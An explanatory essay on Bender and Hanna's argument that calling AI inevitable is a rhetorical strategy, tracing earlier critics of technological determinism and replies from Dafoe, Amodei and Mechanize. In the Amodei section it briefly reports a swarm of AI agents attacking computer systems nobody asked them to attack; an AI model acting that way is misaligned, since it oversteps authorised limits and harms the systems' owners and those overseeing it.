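# Bender and Hanna's argument that "AI inevitability" is a rhetorical strategy

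## What Bender and Hanna argue

*The AI Con*, published by HarperCollins in May 2025, is a book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna about how technology companies oversell artificial intelligence (AI) and what other people can do about it. Bender is a professor at the University of Washington and a co-author of the 2021 paper that called large language models "stochastic parrots". (Large language models, the core of chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text.) Hanna, formerly of Google's Ethical AI team, directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The book draws much of its material from their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which began in August 2022 as a series of livestreams on Twitch mocking a very long blog post by a Google researcher.

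Bender and Hanna reject as false the claim that AI is bound to come, or is "here to stay", so that people can only adapt to it. They think the claim is useful to the people who make it, because a public that believes it will stop asking for a say. Their book is mainly about hype and has no chapter on inevitability. They make the argument most bluntly in interviews and short pieces that came out after the book.

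When Bender and Hanna write that AI does not work, they are writing about the systems that existed when they wrote the book. In the preface they place themselves in "late 2024", and the interviewer in *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a 2025 podcast episode from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, says they finished the book in September 2024.

### Three senses of "inevitable"

A person who calls AI inevitable may mean any of three things. Inevitability of capability means that more and more capable AI systems will appear whatever anyone decides. Inevitability of adoption means that people will use AI throughout work, schools and public services whatever anyone decides. Inevitability of terms means that nobody can change who controls AI, who profits from it or what rules it operates under. Someone can easily accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, they can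 expect the systems to keep improving and still believe that a school board can keep them out of its classrooms, or that a legislature can make the systems' owners pay for the books they copied.

Bender and Hanna do not separate the claims about capability, adoption and terms, and they attack all three, sometimes together. They dismiss the claim about capability, and Publishers Weekly opens its review of *The AI Con* with a line from the book: "The AI project has always been more fantasy than reality". On adoption and terms, they argue that people have choices and should use them.

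Bender and Hanna object to the label "AI", not to automation as such. In chapter 1 they approve of spell-checkers and of image-processing tools that show radiologists which parts of a scan need scrutiny. "AI", they write, is a marketing term that covers at least five different kinds of automation: making decisions (bail, loans, benefits), classifying inputs, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. Lumping these together supports the inevitability claim. If one "intelligence" drives them all, then a chatbot's fluency looks like progress in every area, and people become readier to accept automation in, say, the allocation of social benefits. If the five are seen as unrelated, each has to be justified separately.

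### From fear of missing out to resignation

Bender and Hanna use "AI hype" to mean overselling that works largely through the fear of being left behind. In Chapter 1, consumers are warned that they will look like backward Luddites if they abstain, managers that they will lose to competitors if they wait, programmers that they will miss deadlines, and teachers that they will send students unprepared into a workplace full of AI. Each warning assumes that other people will inevitably adopt AI and treats this as a reason to join them. The fear therefore loses its force for anyone who doubts that forecast or dislikes where adoption leads. In the KQED interview, Bender responds to it by asking, "where is everybody going?"

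Bender and Hanna write in chapter 1 that the companies and investors behind chatbots have a deep financial interest in the public seeing their technology as "a pervasive and all-powerful foregone conclusion". They cite Microsoft's January 2023 announcement that it meant to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the $27.1 billion that venture capitalists put into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of their investments for that quarter. Many of those companies had no clear path to making money. Investors in such a company are paying for what it might become, so it has every reason to present that future as certain. In the interview, Bender calls the resulting habit of speech "citations to the future", in which people concede that a product has problems now but point to what it is going to do. She remarks that nobody buys a car that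 gets 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will get 50.

Bender and Hanna find an older version of the same pressure in the Cold War, when the founders of AI research won military funding by pointing to the Soviets. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) extends the point to the present rivalry between states. She calls the assumption that AI is "an inevitable future that everyone must race towards" a colonialist viewpoint that casts technology companies as the advanced powers and everyone else as catching up.

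Bender and Hanna also make a political argument, mainly in interviews, that people who believe AI is coming regardless will see no point in bargaining over it, voting on it or declining to use it. Bender told KQED that technology companies want people to believe that AI is definitely coming and that "Even if you don't like it, you have to resign yourself to it." She called this "a bid to steal our agency because the future is not written". In *Beyond the Hype*, a short summary of their book for a book club's website, Bender and Hanna write that the sellers would like people to "voluntarily give up our agency in these matters". The second wording describes the process better, because people who could refuse, organise or legislate keep the power to do so but stop using it when they come to believe that it makes no difference.

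Chapter 1 does not go as far. On page 17, just after the sentence about the foregone conclusion, Bender and Hanna add that because anyone can try these products, workers, consumers and regulators have many more openings for holding the makers to account. They do not write there that the perception of inevitability weakens such efforts. Their causal claim is about hype in general. People who can spot it, they argue, make better decisions about automation and are better placed to press for policies that constrain how others use it. *Beyond the Hype* makes the connection between inevitability and accountability explicit under the heading "None of this is inevitable", where it goes directly from denying inevitability to regulation and labour contracts.

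### Boosters, doomers and a shared premise

Bender and Hanna call people who say AI will solve humanity's great problems boosters, and people who say it may kill or disempower humanity doomers. They argue that these seemingly opposed groups both assume powerful AI is coming. Their book opens with a forum that US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held in late 2023, where he asked attendees for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Answers reportedly ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna object to the question itself, because any answer takes the arrival of powerful AI for granted.

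In the KQED interview, Bender says that AI boosters and doomers both hold that AI is a thing, that it is "imminent" and that it is "inevitable"; they differ over whether it will kill everyone or fix everything. The book makes the same point. In chapter 1, Bender and Hanna write that hype depends on worst-case scenarios as well as rosy ones, and that talk of doom flatters the people building AI by making them look powerful, "if not godlike". It also draws attention away from people whom automated systems have already hurt, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 after a facial recognition system matched his driver's licence photo to footage of another man. In a chapter 7 passage that Ethics Unwrapped (2025), a University of Texas site, reproduces, they describe the effect on everyone else. With boosters promoting AI so loudly and doomers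 as the loudest opposition, "it can seem impossible to see a way through".

AI boosters and doomers agree that very capable AI is possible and may come soon, which Bender and Hanna deny, but they don't all treat it as inevitable. A doomer who signs a letter asking laboratories to pause training evidently thinks that they could pause. *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"* (Wink, 2026) includes notes on the whole book, which say that Bender and Hanna criticised such a letter. In the interview, Hanna replies that many people who worry about catastrophe work in the industry or move in the same circles, and that few of them are against building AI. That is a fair description of some of them, but not of those who want the building to stop, who share with the boosters only a belief about how powerful the technology could become.

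### The objection to alignment research

The book's fullest statement about inevitability comes in chapter 6, on boosters and doomers, and concerns alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Bender and Hanna write that they "fundamentally disagree" with a premise in the idea of alignment, "that AI development is inevitable". The passage is best known from a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con* on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, which quotes it at length. Wink, a much friendlier reader, recorded the same words about inevitability in his notes, so the core of the quotation has two sources. The review is the only source for the four reasons that follow it, though three of them have close parallels elsewhere in Bender and Hanna's work.

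The reasons are these:

1. What companies now develop as "AI" does not work, and is not helpful, for an overwhelmingly large share of the people alive, especially outside the rich countries.
2. There is no clear, precise definition of AI.
3. No solid evidence shows that AI research, now or over the past seventy years, is on a path to that undefined destination.
4. The development of mass automation tools is not socially desirable.

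Bender and Hanna's argument needs independent grounds for thinking that AI is not inevitable. Showing that a claim benefits the people who make it does not show that the claim is false. An umbrella seller has an interest in forecasting rain, but the forecast may still be right. Without these grounds, what they say about foregone conclusions and stolen agency would only be a comment on the motives of people who call AI inevitable.

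The argument does not require the speakers to be lying, which would be hard to prove. Although the book's title suggests a swindle and Bender and Hanna write of "con men", they grant in chapter 1 that some sellers "seem to believe their own marketing", and add that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". Bender similarly says that some middle managers who press AI tools on their staff find AI a handy excuse for layoffs, while others have really bought into the idea. Someone who sincerely believes in inevitability discourages resistance as effectively as someone who only claims to, and perhaps more so.

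The four reasons bear on different senses of "inevitable", some more strongly than others. One is that present systems fail most people, but this is a reason to expect slow or patchy adoption only if institutions avoid tools that fail. The book gives many examples of failing tools being adopted, by police forces, insurers, and a lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. As evidence about capability, these failures also cover only systems as of 2024, so they are little guide to what later systems will do.

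The complaint about definition is stronger than it may look. If nobody can say what "AI" or "artificial general intelligence" would be, then "it is inevitable" has no definite content, and the speaker has to supply some. But the complaint also weakens the reason that comes after it, because nobody can show whether research is on a path to something undefined. To make the dispute factual, somebody has to name particular abilities, such as translating asylum claims, writing software or proving theorems, and look at how they have developed. Whether such abilities are inevitable then becomes an empirical question, and the evidence on it has changed a good deal since Bender and Hanna finished writing. The reviewer's example is that AI now produces new mathematical proofs.

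People can oppose mass automation because it is socially undesirable, but that gives no reason to expect them to succeed unless they also have enough power to prevent it. People who call AI inevitable deny that such power exists, so its existence needs support. Chapter 1 provides a little, in two examples. In August 2020, an algorithm assigned British school-leavers their A-level grades, partly on the basis of earlier results at their schools. Hundreds protested outside Downing Street, and the government withdrew the grades and used teachers' assessments instead. In November 2022, Meta took down Galactica, a language model for science, three days after releasing it, while scientists were sharing fake citations it had produced. These two reversals do not show that AI adoption is reversible in general, but they do show that a system can still be withdrawn after it is introduced.

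None of the four reasons touches inevitability of terms. For that one has to turn to what the authors propose.

### What they propose instead

Chapter 7 contains three rules for governments, which Mulvihill's review of the chapter, *CBR*, gives with page references. Governments should enforce existing laws without exempting AI, draw bright lines around unacceptable uses, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful. The third rule would change the most. At present, a product is usually released first and its critics must then document the damage, whereas under this rule a company would have to show that its product was not harmful before releasing it. This responds to the claim that AI's adoption is inevitable, as well as the claim that its terms are, because much of the feeling that AI simply arrives comes from nobody having to ask permission.

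Bender and Hanna also challenge boosters who say that innovating quickly is a moral imperative because AI is going to save everyone. This seems inconsistent with the claim that AI is inevitable. If nothing can stop AI, nobody needs to be told that stopping it would be wrong. Boosters can avoid the inconsistency by saying that only the timing is open, but then people can still decide the timing, and a good deal can depend on it.

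Labour contracts are the second instrument. *Beyond the Hype* calls for agreements that "keep us in control of our work". In a conversation recorded on 22 May 2025 and published in *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Bender called laws that protect workers' right to organise "a really important kind of AI regulation". Hanna listed unions with contract language on generative AI, including that of the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023. She also acknowledged that few American workers belong to a union, that organising data workers across borders is very hard, and that none of this necessarily bursts the bubble. According to Wink's notes, the book also argues for more unions, but only the summary explicitly moves from "not inevitable" to collective bargaining.

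That leaves refusal and ridicule, which anyone can practise. Towards the end of chapter 7, Bender and Hanna write that people in a position to resist should do so, and they cite the Luddites among their precedents. They also encourage readers to make fun of friends who post AI-generated pictures, because they consider synthetic media "cheap and tacky". They call this, only half-jokingly, "ridicule as praxis". AI's inevitability seems plausible largely because everyone appears to accept it, so public ridicule also has a serious use, which is to show other sceptics that they are not alone. Bender told KQED that one of the joys of the book had been hearing from people who had thought they were the only sceptic in their workplace.

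### The comparison with plastic

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, a newsletter post that the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) republished, Bender compares refusing AI to living without plastic. She wrote it a week after the 2025 World Science Fiction Convention, where people had asked her how to talk their relatives out of using chatbots. Living without plastic in the United States today, she writes, is "an extremely expensive endeavor" in money and time, because so many systems depend on it. AI is not yet so deeply integrated, though corporate interests are pushing for it to be, so she believes that "every act of refusal is especially powerful and meaningful now".

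The comparison with plastic concedes that dependence on AI could become very hard to undo, and that "here to stay" could turn from a sales pitch into a fair description. It doesn't imply that adoption is inevitable from the start, because avoiding plastic is difficult but possible, and it became difficult through a long series of decisions that might have gone otherwise. Bender is therefore claiming that the future is open for now, and that people who act as though AI were inevitable are helping to make it so. One member of her audience, who used an image generator to make pictures for role-playing games, was finally swayed by an argument of this kind, that every use strengthens the case for training the next system and building the next data centre.

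It also explains why Bender asks for less than her tone might suggest. Her goal in the post is "making 'no' a viable option" rather than a full ban. Her model is a campaign by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, that reminds travellers they may decline facial recognition at US airports. She declines every time, to keep up the habit and to make it easier for the next person. She was still giving this advice in a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, where she said that each refusal makes another one easier, for oneself and for others. An option that nobody uses tends to disappear, and the plastic comparison is a warning about how that happens. Bender does not explain in the post how to tell when it has happened, or at what degree of integration refusing AI would become as difficult as refusing plastic.

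## Other critics who called technological inevitability a political claim

Critics of earlier machines made much the same complaint as Bender and Hanna. They attacked what scholars call technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must follow. A person can hold either part of this view without the other. The first is that each invention leads to the next, whoever is in charge. The second is that once a machine exists, jobs, laws and habits have to adapt to it. Few academics now admit to believing either. *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, an article in the journal *Representations*, counts "technological determinism" among academic insults, a label that critics apply to people who don't know they hold the view. Managers, ministers and salespeople still talk as if determinism were true. Their critics say that they gain by it, because it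 hides the fact that somebody made a decision.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Their name now means someone who fears new technology, which labour historians think is unfair. In a 1952 essay, Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, so workers put pressure on an employer by wrecking his property. Knitters in Nottinghamshire broke stocking frames, which had existed for two centuries. They objected to masters who used the frames to make shoddy goods and undercut wages, and they often spared the frames of masters who paid the customary rate. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, did object to a machine itself. They had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against it, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809.

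The spread of machinery needed considerable help from the state, including about 12,000 soldiers, more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808, and an 1812 law that made frame-breaking punishable by death. Yet manufacturers and their allies in Parliament treated it as the natural course of trade. The new work that was supposed to replace the old was also slow to come. In a comment on Noble's *Progress Without People*, which begins with the Luddites, Hobsbawm noted that jobs in the mechanised industry did not multiply for a generation.

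David Noble, a historian of technology, wanted to reclaim the name "Luddite" because employers were using it against anyone who tried to keep a job or some control over it. He also admired the Luddites for judging machines by what they were doing to workers at the time rather than by what somebody promised for later. Bender's complaint about "citations to the future" is very similar.

### How a machine becomes indispensable

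Joseph Weizenbaum, himself an AI researcher, also called technological inevitability a political claim. In the 1960s, as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed by how readily they credited it with understanding, and he became a critic of his own field. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he focused more on what people should let computers do than on what computers could do.

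Weizenbaum's colleagues called the computer itself inevitable. In a 1972 article he mocked the standard essay on computers and society, whose author lists the benefits, often adds that the social order would have collapsed without computers, and then dismisses any dangers as solvable with more technology. He answered in his 1976 book, and Nicholas Carr's *Eliza's world* (2008) reproduces part of that answer. After the war, American banks, welfare offices and air defences faced more work than their existing methods could handle. They could have reorganised, for example by handing decisions to local offices. Instead they bought computers, which let them keep their structure, and then built so much around the computers that removing them would have wrecked the whole system. By 1976 society could not do without computers, but only because of how people had used them. Bender makes a similar argument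 when she compares AI with plastic.

In a much-quoted line from his book, Weizenbaum calls inevitability a myth that tranquillises the conscience, because whoever believes it no longer feels responsible. He insisted that people had made choices and could have chosen otherwise. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* makes the political point that people who think they are trusting a computer are in fact yielding to the political and economic forces that direct it.

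The weak point in Weizenbaum's argument is that he could only suppose reorganising would have worked, because nobody ran a large bank without computers through the 1960s. To show that a choice existed, somebody had to find a rejected design and the reasons for rejecting it.

### The choice of machine tools

In *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, Noble (2011) set out to show how society shapes technology, which he said scholars had begun to claim but had rarely shown. He chose machine tools, which cut the metal parts of other machines, because he considered them "the guts of modern industry". Engineers and managers called the shift from skilled machinists to program-guided tools inevitable and presented it as ordinary technical progress.

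By the 1940s manufacturers could automate a tool that made one part over and over. General-purpose tools, which made small batches of many different parts, were harder, because a machinist had to set up and steer each job. EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists four ways of automating them that engineers considered:

- In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a device recorded the movements, and the tool then repeated them.
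- In tracer control, the tool followed the outline of a model.
- In plugboard control, someone set the sequence of operations by plugging in wires.
- In numerical control, a programmer described the part mathematically and converted the description into commands for the tool.

These methods differ in who creates the program. Under record-playback, the program is a recording of the machinist's movements, so the company still depends on the machinist. Under numerical control, office staff write the program, and the person at the machine is supposed to watch. Noble argues that industry rejected equally promising methods because they left skilled workers in control of production. General Electric invented record-playback in 1946 and 1947. In 1946, a year of major strikes, the company's president, Charles E. Wilson, said that the problems of the United States came down to "Russia abroad, labor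 at home".

Between 1949 and 1959, the US Air Force and MIT developed numerical control for machine tools. The military, motivated by rivalry with the Soviet Union, spent $62 million on development alone. According to Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the engineers expected programming to be trivial because they did not know how much of a machinist's skill was unwritten. The early tools performed poorly, cost more than they saved and were too expensive for small firms. Commercial buyers would probably have abandoned them, at least for a while, but the Air Force continued to support them.

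This is good evidence that efficiency alone did not decide the matter, but weaker evidence that control over workers did. Recording a machinist's movements can only reproduce what a machinist is able to make, and the Air Force wanted curved aircraft parts that were extremely hard to cut by hand, so the two methods were not equally promising for those parts. EBSCO attributes the success of numerical control both to its ability to automate general-purpose tools and to the greater control it gave management. Most buyers must have found these reasons hard to separate.

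Noble thought that determinism hid this sort of decision. He called it a "legitimating prop for capitalism" that makes existing arrangements seem necessary, gives people an excuse not to change them, and ties people to the plans of those in command. He wrote that "technology does not necessitate" but offers a range of possibilities, within the limits of matter and energy, from which people choose. Technical change can feel inevitable, he explained, because it looks like a single line when everybody yields to the people who oversee it.

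The book had what the Society for the History of Technology calls a "distinctly polarized reception", and Noble later wrote that MIT had fired him for it. Two of the better objections appear in an exchange of letters between Kuttner and James Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool company, wrote that big aerospace plants had fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled tools in use. Most were in small job shops, where he thought the tools made the work more skilled. Fallows admired the history but objected to the implication that numerical control and automation "almost inevitably" oppress and deskill workers. If Fallows read him correctly, Noble rejected one kind of inevitability but implied another, which he disavows in his preface.

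Later evidence supports part of what each side said. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, follows the computerised successors of these tools from 1970 to 2010. Industries more exposed to them raised their productivity and cut production jobs, so managers who bought them gained more than control over workers. But union members largely avoided the job losses. Unionised and non-unionised workplaces adopted much the same machines, and the consequences depended on whether workers could bargain. This suggests that the terms of adoption were not inevitable, but it is little evidence against the claim that adoption itself was.

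Noble was less hopeful than his slogan suggests. In a preface dated 2010, he wrote that lasting technological alternatives require a prior shift in power and do not bring one about themselves. When he conceived the book in the 1970s, American unions seemed about to win such a shift, but by the time he finished it they were in retreat.

### Sleepwalking, excuses and "inevitabilism"

Noble described managers who mostly knew what they wanted. Langdon Winner, a political theorist whom Noble thanks in his acknowledgements, worried more about changes that nobody decides on. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described societies drifting from one innovation to the next, with consequences no one had intended, and he later called this sleepwalking. In his account almost everybody treats technical progress as inevitable, so no particular group is to blame. This habit hides the fact that a new technical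 system, much like a law, settles how people will live and work, often for decades, though nobody debates it or votes on it first.

Winner proposed a kind of thoughtful Luddism, in which people take a system apart or do without it for a time to find out how much they depend on it and whether they want to. Refusal then teaches people something even if the system stays, a purpose that Bender's advice to say no at the airport does not spell out. Garlock writes in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society* that by 2001 Winner was complaining that scholars had put so much effort into discrediting determinism that it was no longer fashionable to discuss inevitability.

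Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, explained why discrediting technological determinism had achieved so little. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), she separates determinism as a theory, which academics use to explain history, from determinism as a justification. Employers use the justification when they say that new technology makes redundancies unavoidable, and officials use it when they write that the country must adapt. Neither group got the idea from a theory of history, so refuting the theory does not stop them from using it to avoid defending the redundancies or the policy on its merits. Wyatt wanted her colleagues to study this use of determinism instead of taking pride in having outgrown it. Her distinction also limits what the critics can prove, because an employer may use determinism as an excuse even when competition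 really would have forced the change.

Shoshana Zuboff calls this justification "inevitabilism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She uses the word for the belief, which she found almost everywhere among technology executives and engineers, that everything will soon be connected and companies will be able to know and act on all of it. She thinks this belief conceals a business model. One of her examples is that Google stored people's search histories. When the public noticed, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said that search engines do keep this information for some time. Zuboff replied that the company, not the search engine, keeps the records, because it makes money from them, and that it could run a search engine without keeping them. This is a clear case of inevitability of terms, because Zuboff accepts search itself and disputes only the conditions that Google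 presented as part of it.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs made the charge briefly in a 2025 note on the phrase "AI is here to stay". He suggests replacing "AI" with "cancer", which is also here to stay and which people fight as hard as they can. Jacobs does not say that AI is that bad, and he grants that shutting down the AI companies would be very difficult, if not impossible. He objects that people say "here to stay" to avoid the question of whether AI is any good. Many people who use the phrase are giving practical advice and would happily discuss the merits, so the comparison proves less than it seems to. But it does show that the phrase alone doesn't settle the question. Jacobs's argument doesn't depend on Bender and Hanna's belief that the technology is mostly a fantasy, so someone who expects AI to keep improving quickly can accept all of it.

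### Competition as a reason some paths are hard to refuse

Allan Dafoe gave the strongest scholarly answer to this tradition in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He recalls that people in the Cornell department where he started a doctorate told him determinism was a straw man. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the question.

Dafoe thinks each side is right at its own scale. Historians who look closely at a workshop, as Noble did, find people arguing and choosing, while those who look across centuries find patterns that nobody chose, such as the steady growth in societies' energy use. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he compared the first group to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones. In his analogy, these scientists would be wrong to laugh at a colleague who had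 noticed that the water rises when the Moon is overhead, even if that colleague could not yet say why.

In Dafoe's account, military and economic competition plays the Moon's part. When a new technology appears, every group is at first free to ignore it. Once one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. An old argument against determinism was that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe agrees and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

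Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, the government brought gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Japanese smiths still made matchlocks in small numbers, so Dafoe goes too far when he says the country forgot the technology, but Japan did fall far behind. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had collapsed, and the new government began copying Western industry as fast as it could.

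Dafoe also responds to the charge that calling advanced AI inevitable denies citizens a say in it. People who want to shape history, he says, need an accurate idea of what they can change. If they work for changes that competition will cancel out, they waste effort that could have made a lasting difference elsewhere. On this view, a true claim of inevitability helps people who resist decide where to focus. The critics have no general answer to this argument, because whether it holds depends on whether the particular claim is true.

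The mechanism applies to fewer cases than people who appeal to competition tend to assume. The technology must give its users an advantage over rivals who abstain, and those rivals must be unable to shelter from the consequences. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, objected that Britain does not plan its cities or housing in fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks claims about national security still move governments. It would be hard to argue that a town must put chatbots in its primary schools because a neighbouring town has done so. Competition can also take a long time to overcome a refusal. The Tokugawa refusal lasted about two centuries before it failed.

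Dafoe admits that because wars are rare, competition works mostly through people's expectations of it, so an observer could equally well attribute its effects to ideology. If governments and companies act on what they believe about a rival, people who can shape those beliefs can create the competitive pressure they describe. The Air Force paid for numerical control during a real contest with the Soviet Union. But that contest did not show that numerical control was better than record-playback, and although the tools worked badly for ten years, no one lost a war because of it. Dafoe may well be right that competition would have forced American industry to automate machining in some way, and Noble can still be right that people chose how to do it and who would be in charge afterwards.

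### What Bender and Hanna take from these critics

Bender and Hanna explicitly claim Weizenbaum as a predecessor. In chapter 1, they write that, like him, they are trying to explain how these systems work, dispel the idea that the systems think, and offer a better way to picture them. These aims owe more to his work on ELIZA than to his writing about inevitability. Their remark about a "foregone conclusion" contrasts his time with theirs. Weizenbaum was warning computer scientists who took military money, while they face startups that depend on venture capital. They also cite the Luddites. Bender and Hanna's argument closely resembles those of Noble, Wyatt and Zuboff, but the resemblance does not establish that they borrowed from them.

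Bender and Hanna's own contribution is largely about selling. Noble's determinists were managers and engineers, and Wyatt's were employers and officials, all with authority over the people who had to adapt. The companies Bender and Hanna describe have to persuade customers who could decline, so they need the inevitability claim more, but it is also easier to defy. Bender and Hanna's remedies also go further than most. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* objects to the popular talk of "guardrails" because it leaves the development of the technology alone and asks people only to limit the damage. Bender and Hanna demand proof of harmlessness before release, which would constrain development itself.

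Bender and Hanna also claim that the technology does not work, and the older critics were more careful on this point. The banks Weizenbaum described did run on their computers, and Google's search engine did find things. Numerical control was a poor investment in the 1950s, but its successors raised productivity. That improvement does not undermine Noble's argument, because he needed to show only that there was more than one way to build the machines and divide control of them. Bender and Hanna's case against the inevitability of capability does depend on how well the systems perform, and AI has improved far more since 2024 than machine tools did in their first ten years.

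## Replies from people who think AI's progress is real

AI has improved greatly since Bender and Hanna finished their book in 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take skilled people. In March 2025, that length was about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report up to 27 hours for public models, mostly on software tasks with checkable answers.

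AI has also settled some famous problems in mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are identical except for some minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the grid, and the proofs show that for the permanent it grows faster than any polynomial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists had long treated the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in their field. A few days earlier, Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized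 Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Somebody had asked Aaronson at dinner the night before whether that would take an AI several more years, and he greeted the result with a joke about Bender's phrase in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Many people also use these systems. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people worldwide.

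Bender and Hanna give four reasons for denying that AI is inevitable, and this evidence most weakens their claim that nothing shows AI research to be on a path to its goal. The path is now easy to see for particular abilities, such as proving theorems or doing a day's programming. Their statement that AI "does not work" is now false of programming and mathematics. They add in the same sentence that AI does not help an overwhelmingly large share of humanity. That claim is easier to defend, since most people do not use OpenAI's products in a given week and those who do may be no better off.

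The complaint that nobody has defined AI still holds. In *"The AI Con" Con*, the Bentham's Bulldog reviewer answers that "explosion" is hard to define too, and things still explode. But the label "AI" covers unrelated technologies, as Bender repeated in 2026, so an AI system's proof in algebra is not evidence about whether a police force's face matching works. The remaining reason, that mass automation is socially undesirable, is a value judgement, and test scores have no bearing on it.

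The evidence also leaves open whether the progress was inevitable. Models improved because companies spent a great deal of money improving them. People who agree that the progress is real disagree sharply about what would have happened if governments had forbidden that work, and the models' record cannot settle the disagreement.

### "We can't stop the bus"

The best-known statement that AI's progress cannot be stopped comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about studying what goes on inside AI models. He called progress "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", but thought that people could still change the order in which things are built, the uses they choose and the details of the rollout. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. He therefore claimed that advances in capability are inevitable,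 but denied, at least in part, that adoption and its terms are.

Even in 2025 he thought the speed could be changed to some extent. He wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would give democracies some time to understand their models before building stronger ones. Without such a lead, he wrote, rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

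In January 2026, Amodei was still calling humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still opposed a halt, and he defended his earlier view by saying that a pause in 2023 would have been no use, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He did not flatly contradict himself, since people may be able to slow progress that they cannot stop. But he now treated the speed of progress as something companies and governments could control, rather than the result of irresistible forces. In November, in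 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and he delayed his own company's next training run.

Bender and Hanna could fairly take this as support. Amodei described less of AI's development as unstoppable once he wanted it to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race, adds that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", and asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had conceded that people can set the pace, so Karpf's disagreement with him was about who should set it.

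Amodei's 2025 essay says that the forces behind AI are too powerful to stop but does not argue for it at any length. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil do, in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody can choose the order freely.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do. In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, found the same way of smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day.
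3. Societies with no contact arrive at similar technologies. When Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigated fields, gridded cities, tax officials and a standing army.
4. When a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to prevent it fail. AI that replaces workers will have that advantage over AI that assists them, because an assisted cleaner can be in only one room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.

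They also answer two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could give up nuclear power because they could use coal and gas instead. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to bring benefits, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

Simultaneous invention shows that somebody will probably assemble the parts of an invention once they exist, but not that the parts have to exist. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it, but it was available only because chip makers and their customers had paid for it. The Aztecs are an awkward example because, after ten thousand years of separation from Eurasia, they had no steel, guns or wheeled transport, so societies can evidently go without important technologies for a very long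 time. The Spanish conquest does support the fourth step, though smallpox and local allies helped the Spanish a good deal.

The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, Dafoe's mechanism of competition, and has the same limits. Barnett and colleagues' reply about cloning is reasonable, but it leaves few real historical tests of their claim. They choose nuclear weapons as the true test. Governments failed to prevent the bomb, but only nine states have one, although many others could have built one, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If AI followed that pattern, much about its spread and use would still be undecided.

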